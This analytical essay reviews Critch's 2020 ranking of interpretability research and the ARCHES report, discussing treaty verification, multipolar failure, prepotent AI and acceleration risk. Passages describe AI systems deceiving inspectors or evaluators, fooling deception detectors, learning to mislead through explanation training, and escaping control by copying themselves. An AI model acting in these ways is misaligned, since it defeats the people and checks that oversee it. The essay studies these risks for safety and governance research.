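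Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, reach a similar judgement. They argue that showing a model has no hidden objectives requires evidence from inside the model, and that interpretability can't yet supply enough of it on its own. They present this evidence as a complement to the methods of Baker and colleagues, which mostly concern the infrastructure around a model. In one experiment they cite, simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity caught 95–99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. But the experiment required access that independent inspectors don't have, and it didn't test a model that a government had trained to defeat the detector.

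Such access would also expose secrets. A model's weights, the learned values that make it work, are among its owner's most valuable assets, and a rival who obtained them could copy the model or look for ways to fool it. Baker and colleagues note that past verification methods had to avoid leaks that would create serious security risks. They favour methods that let inspectors confirm a claim without seeing the underlying data. For interpretability, this might mean running tools on hardware that both sides trust and releasing only the result. The parties would have to agree on the tools in advance, which would give anyone who intended to cheat time to prepare.

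Detection also has to lead to a response. In Capraro and Halpern's model, the other player notices the change of plan early enough to defect in the same round. A state that learned of a violation a year later might already have lost whatever the treaty protected. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement, doesn't cover what happens after detection. It also leaves open how the United States and China would each check that the other was properly enforcing the rules at home.

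### Whether opacity between institutions is the main danger

Critch's third reason matters less if institutions can manage powerful AI without special effort to make it readable to outsiders. In the comments on Critch's post, Paul Christiano leaned towards thinking they can. He expected aligned AI systems to work through existing institutions. A government whose AI does what the government wants could use it to negotiate and enforce agreements, much as it uses diplomats and lawyers now.

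Critch replied that such systems must also be transparent and legibly fair to the rest of society. Under a treaty, for example, an aligned model will give its own government accurate answers, but it will also mislead foreign inspectors if that government wants it to. Better alignment therefore gives a rival no reason to believe the model's answers. History supports Christiano's view, though, because for decades states that could not read one another's intentions have made arms treaties by choosing limits they could check. They may be able to do the same with computing power.

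Critch illustrated the danger in a March 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. In its main story, companies adopt software that automates management, and the most automated ones outcompete the rest. These companies increasingly trade with one another, in sectors from raw materials to construction, until they no longer depend on human workers or customers. Their activities become so fast and complex that even their own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people are sure that something is wrong, they rely on the companies too heavily to stop them. Although no single system sets out to kill anyone, the companies gradually use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and breathable air.

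The story makes it plausible that a disaster could come from the interaction of many systems, but a scenario can't show how likely that is. A defender of Christiano's view could answer that owners of truly aligned systems would ask them where events were heading and get an honest answer. Interpretability might help boards and regulators see the problem sooner, but it would not remove the competitive pressure, because a company that slowed down alone would still lose business. The companies would need an agreement to slow down together, and a way to check that the others were keeping it.

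Rohin Shah ranked the risks differently from Critch, who thought that companies already had strong reasons to make AI systems robust and responsive to what people want, and that governance would be much harder. Shah agreed that the commercial incentives were strong, but he still estimated a roughly 10% chance that, without a special effort to prevent it, AI systems that don't try to do what people want would cause an existential catastrophe. He was also much more optimistic than Critch that ordinary governance would cope. If Shah is right, interpretability does more good by helping developers catch misaligned models than by helping rivals trust each other, and Critch's first reason deserves more weight than his third.

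## The ARCHES report and the risk of speeding up AI development

If Shah ranks the risks correctly, the best case for interpretability is one that Critch and David Krueger had already made in *ARCHES*, dated June 2020, five months before the post. *ARCHES* treats interpretability mainly as a way for developers to find out whether a system is dangerous before they release it.

Critch and Krueger examine 29 directions for technical research and deliberately don't rank them. They knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at length, and wanted to show researchers already worried about it where they might begin. They also discuss how work in each direction could do harm. They write that if they had kept only the directions with no possible bad effects, the result would have been "a very empty document".

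Critch and Krueger describe the relationship between people and AI as delegation, in which a person or institution hands a task to one or more AI systems. To delegate safely, people have to understand what a system will do, be able to tell it what they want, and have a way to regain control when understanding and instruction fail. Interpretability is part of understanding, which Critch and Krueger call comprehension.

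### Prepotent AI

Critch wrote *ARCHES* partly to introduce the concept of "prepotent" AI. A system or technology is prepotent if its deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through farming and industry, and if no group of people could then stop or reverse the change, even if everyone agreed to try. An AI system that remade the world economy but that governments could still switch off would meet only the first condition.

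Prepotence doesn't require human-level intelligence. A virus can kill an animal far more intelligent than itself, because it only has to get past the immune system. An AI system might likewise become unstoppable through a single ability, such as copying itself faster than people can respond or persuading nations to give up control of their resources.

Prepotence also doesn't require a single system. Critch and Krueger had already sketched the economy of automated companies that Critch later described in his 2021 story. Once that economy no longer needed people, people would have nothing left to bargain with, and the economy as a whole could be prepotent even though no one had set out to build it.

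Critch and Krueger think a prepotent system would probably cause extinction unless its makers took great care. People need breathable air, drinkable water and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines already work under the ocean and on Mars. Most large changes to the planet would make it uninhabitable for people. They therefore call a prepotent system "misaligned" if humanity could not survive its deployment. This differs from alignment in the post's narrow sense, since a system could do exactly what its owner wanted and still kill everyone.

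### Checking a system before its release

The first of the 29 directions is "transparency and explainability". Critch and Krueger introduce it by describing experiments on image-recognition programs. One network classified small pictures with 86% accuracy, but researchers could make it misclassify about 68% of them by changing a single pixel in each. Another network classified a toy turtle as a rifle from almost every angle. People can often predict a colleague's behaviour by imagining themselves in the colleague's place. Nobody could have predicted these mistakes that way, so developers need other ways to understand their systems.

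Critch and Krueger compare interpretability tools to the records that businesses must keep for the tax authorities, which make it harder to spend money on illegal activities unnoticed. They hope that developers could require similar records of an AI system's reasoning and spot dangerous patterns before the system acts on them. The comparison makes the task look easier than it is, because an auditor already knows what an invoice means. Developers can log every internal state of an AI system, but interpretability researchers still have to work out what those states mean.

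The purpose of all this is to give developers a high degree of confidence, before deployment, that a powerful system is safe. Critch and Krueger sort the ways in which an unsurvivable system might come into use into five types, and they think transparency and explainability could reduce three of them:

- **Unrecognised prepotence.** The developers don't realise how powerful the system is or will become.
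- **Unrecognised misalignment.** They may know that it is prepotent, but wrongly believe that humanity would survive it.
- **Involuntary deployment.** They know that the system is dangerous, but it gets out through an accident, a theft or its own efforts.

Interpretability helps least directly with involuntary deployment, where Critch and Krueger suggest using it to inspect any AI that guards a laboratory's computers. They don't claim that interpretability would reduce the other two types of risk. In one, somebody releases a deadly system on purpose, and understanding the system better would not stop them. In the other, the danger comes from combining the work of several teams, so no single team is responsible. A team that understands its own system perfectly could still miss what the system will become once it incorporates an algorithm that another group has published.

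Critch and Krueger also warn about how developers train systems to explain themselves. Suppose a developer rewards a system whenever its explanation convinces a person that its answer is right. If the answer is wrong, only a misleading explanation can earn the reward, so the training teaches the system to deceive people when they most need the truth. They write that explanations should serve to inform users, "never to appease or convince them".

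Critch and Krueger cite research showing that people prefer simple explanations, and they suggest building such preferences into the training of explainable systems. But people may like a simple account of a complicated decision because it leaves out the part that would have worried them. Critch and Krueger also ask researchers to study both what people like and what improves their judgement. A safe training method would have to reward better judgement when the two conflict.

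### From one system to rival institutions

*ARCHES* does not include the post's third reason, cooperation between institutions, in its discussion of transparency and explainability, but the elements of that reason are scattered through the rest of the report.

Direction 12 calls for research on what happens when players in a game can partly or fully see one another's reasoning. Critch and Krueger describe two nations with many spies in each other's governments. If one begins to plan a trade embargo, the other may learn of it early and either give in or impose an embargo first. So transparency can make a conflict start sooner as well as prevent it. They cite some of the same game theory that Critch later used to support his third reason, but they place the direction in the category of one person delegating to one AI system. They mainly ask whether a system could learn to deceive its own developers,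 and use the nations only as an analogy.

Objective 7.1 is to make it easier for companies and states to oversee powerful AI together. Critch and Krueger define collaboration as the exchange of "reliable information and commitments", which is close to what Critch hopes, in the post, that interpretability will make possible. They also list ways collaboration can go wrong, such as institutions colluding against the public or becoming so dependent on one another that the failure of one brings down the rest.

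ARCHES comes closest to Critch's later argument in its discussion of settings with many people and many AI systems. The questions there include how one party can understand a system that another party owns while respecting the owner's privacy, and how it should use a limited number of chances to inspect that system. Elsewhere, ARCHES suggests that greater transparency could help institutions that share control of a system. If they can't agree on whether the system is working properly, one of them may keep shutting it down until it is no longer worth sharing.

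By November Critch had brought these pieces together and put interpretability at the centre of them.

| | *ARCHES*, June 2020 | Critch's post, November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | 29 research directions, unranked | Ten existing research areas, scored |
| Harm to prevent | Human extinction | Extinction or anything as bad |
| Meaning of interpretability | Transparency and explainability taken together | A stricter property, separate from both |
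| Main use of interpretability | Checking a system before release | Checking systems, holding designers to account and supporting agreements |
| How research helps | Better understanding and control of AI | Also by showing that governance demands can be met |
| Main worry about interpretability | Engineers build systems that their tools can't read | Work serves only commercial or military aims |

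The last two rows matter most. In *ARCHES*, an interpretability result does good when developers use it, while in the post it can also do good by proving that a governance demand can be met. That is a reason to work on problems that no developer has yet asked anyone to solve.

The change in emphasis doesn't mean that Critch had changed his mind about where the danger lies. He and Krueger had already written that focusing only on one person and one system could be misleading. In an interview about *ARCHES* for the Future of Life Institute, he named competition among many AI systems and their owners as the most likely source of existential risk, and said industry has no natural incentive to deal with it. He had little room in an unranked survey to say which research followed from that view, and more room in the post.

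### How better tools could do harm

Critch and Krueger's main fear about transparency tools is that they will work well enough to be useful but not well enough to keep people safe. Engineers who can see inside their systems can find faults faster and so build more complicated systems. If the tools then fail on systems that are close to prepotent, developers will have reached the dangerous stage sooner and without the help they were counting on. The tools could fail, for example, if a system that can make plans plans to deceive whoever is assessing it.

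Krueger described a similar trap, which he called the "ditch of danger", in a later talk, *Sociotechnical AI safety*. Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, because it isn't useful. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful, and the incentive to deploy it becomes huge well before anyone can trust it or understands how it works. Partial interpretability could make this worse by giving a company enough insight to sell a system but not enough to vouch for it.

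A second problem arises even if the tools work. Critch and Krueger separate the benefits of research from the effects of deployment. Research on one person and one AI system helps researchers who study more complicated settings. But a breakthrough also leads companies to release systems, and soon many of them are acting for different owners, each designed without accounting for the others. If research on how systems interact hasn't kept up, progress on the case of one person and one system has made the world more dangerous.

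ARCHES gives the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 as a small example, in which competing firms' trading programs helped cause a sudden collapse in American share prices. Interpretability in the narrow, single/single sense would not have been enough, because each firm could have understood its own program completely and still missed the crash, which came from how the programs reacted to one another.

Critch and Krueger also give the optimistic view. States agreed in 1987 to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the danger, without needing a new technology of cooperation. If governments can manage AI in the same way, research on many interacting systems is less urgent. Critch and Krueger don't claim to know which view is right, but they think it wise to prepare for the pessimistic one before the world needs the answers.

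### The acceleration problem in Critch's scores

In the post, Critch predicted that companies would adopt interpretability during the 2020s to speed up their own work, and that for many of them it would become "a crucial bottleneck" in developing products. He said these uses were not his favourite, and that he might lose enthusiasm for the field if all its work came to serve commercial or military goals instead of civic ones.

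This is hard to reconcile with Critch's scores. He gave robustness research and preference learning 1/10 largely because companies would use them to release products sooner. If companies will also use interpretability for this, it needs some further advantage to justify its 8/10.

His exchange with Paul Christiano about robustness helps show what that advantage might be. Critch assumed that companies release a system once it reaches a certain level of reliability. If a system fails on 10% of tasks, engineers cut this by one percentage point a month, and the company will release it at 4%, it will be ready in six months. A method that doubles the engineers' pace makes it ready in three, but no more reliable at release. Christiano thought that companies weigh reliability together with other qualities, such as speed, so a gain in reliability would partly reach the public as a more reliable product.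 Critch replied that reliability dominates these decisions so strongly that he could treat it as the only factor.

On Critch's assumption, an interpretability tool that only helps engineers fix known faults is no better than robustness research. A tool that exposes unknown faults can instead delay a dangerous release, provided that the company acts on the findings or somebody outside can make it do so. For example, if the company's tests show a failure rate of 4% and the tool reveals that the true rate is 6%, the company has to keep working for longer.

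Another difficulty, raised by a commenter called Nisan, is that alignment research could also serve governance in the way Critch wanted. With better alignment methods, governments could reasonably demand that companies not release systems that do things "literally no one wants". Nisan also suspected that some of the group decision methods Critch favoured would depend on first getting one system to do what one person wants. I think Critch has no good reason to credit interpretability, but not alignment, with this benefit to governance.

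 What still separates the two is that outsiders can use interpretability to check on a company, while alignment methods mostly help the company itself.

In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Critch (2024) extended this worry to all technical research, arguing that no field is certain to help humanity because the effect depends on who uses the results. He wrote that advances in safety and alignment almost always speed up AI development, since companies immediately use them to ship products and build better tools for their own developers. This argument makes it harder to defend his 2020 description of interpretability as "a pretty robustly safe" career choice.

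Critch also saw some benefits to speed. If powerful AI arrives late, for instance, developers may have so much spare computing power that its abilities jump suddenly. He was also glad that OpenAI had released GPT-4 quickly, because it helped the public understand and deal with what was happening.

### Whether interpretability speeds up AI

Companies now promote interpretability for the reasons Critch predicted. In *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview with Eric Ho of the interpretability company Goodfire, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital presents the field as core infrastructure for building AI. It lists uses such as choosing training data, finding faults and customising models, all of which could speed up development. It also lists safety assurance and auditing models from abroad. Because the same tools serve both development and safety, a funder can't easily pay for one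 use without the other.

A sales pitch is evidence of what a company hopes to offer, though, not of how much faster its customers work. Other evidence suggests that interpretability has sped up AI development only modestly. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which leaves about a fifth for everything else, including interpretability. This isn't conclusive, because interpretability may have helped Anthropic build the models that now do the research. The performance that Steerling-8B lost in exchange for its readable concepts also suggests a modest effect, since it shows that interpretability by design doesn't add new abilities without a tradeoff.

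How much any acceleration matters depends partly on whether anyone can slow AI down. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks nobody can stop AI's progress but people can choose the order in which they build things. "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it," he writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. On that view, understanding AI sooner is worth a small acceleration. Critch valued time more because he wanted society to agree on treaties before powerful systems came into use. Amodei's company benefits if people accept that progress is unstoppable, which is a reason to examine the claim closely.

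The two views agree more than they seem to, since Critch and Krueger's warning is also about the order in which methods are developed. They feared that methods for one person and one AI system would arrive long before methods for many people and many systems. Interpretability research widens that gap if it helps only developers and narrows it if it lets institutions check one another.

### Whether the field has caught up

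Critch forecast that the neglect of interpretability would fall from 6/10 in 2020 to 2/10 in 2030. At a steady 0.4 points a year, the score would be about 3.6 in late 2026. Only multi-agent reinforcement learning had as large a predicted drop. He expected the neglect of accountability, the other area he rated 8/10 for helpfulness, to fall only from 7 to 5.

The score measures progress relative to need, so money and attention lower it only if they produce results. They have produced some, including Steerling-8B, but Barez and colleagues judge that current methods still explain only a fraction of what models do. These methods also can't rule out hidden objectives on their own.

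*ARCHES* requires high confidence that a powerful system is safe before it is released, and 3.6 looks too low by that standard. The need for interpretability has also grown since 2020, because companies now give their models far more to do. Tools can improve every year and still fall further behind the systems they are meant to explain. Critch's forecast has four years left, and AI systems that do research may close some of the gap in that time, but closing all of it would take much faster progress than the field has made so far.

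The forecast looks more plausible if it refers to the need that companies feel. They have good reason to pay for tools that find faults in their own products, and those tools may be good by 2030. They have much less reason to pay for tools that would convince a rival, or that would still work when a model's owner was trying to fool the inspector. Critch's third reason depends on tools of that kind, which could remain badly neglected even if the field as a whole reached the neglect score of 2/10 that he forecast.
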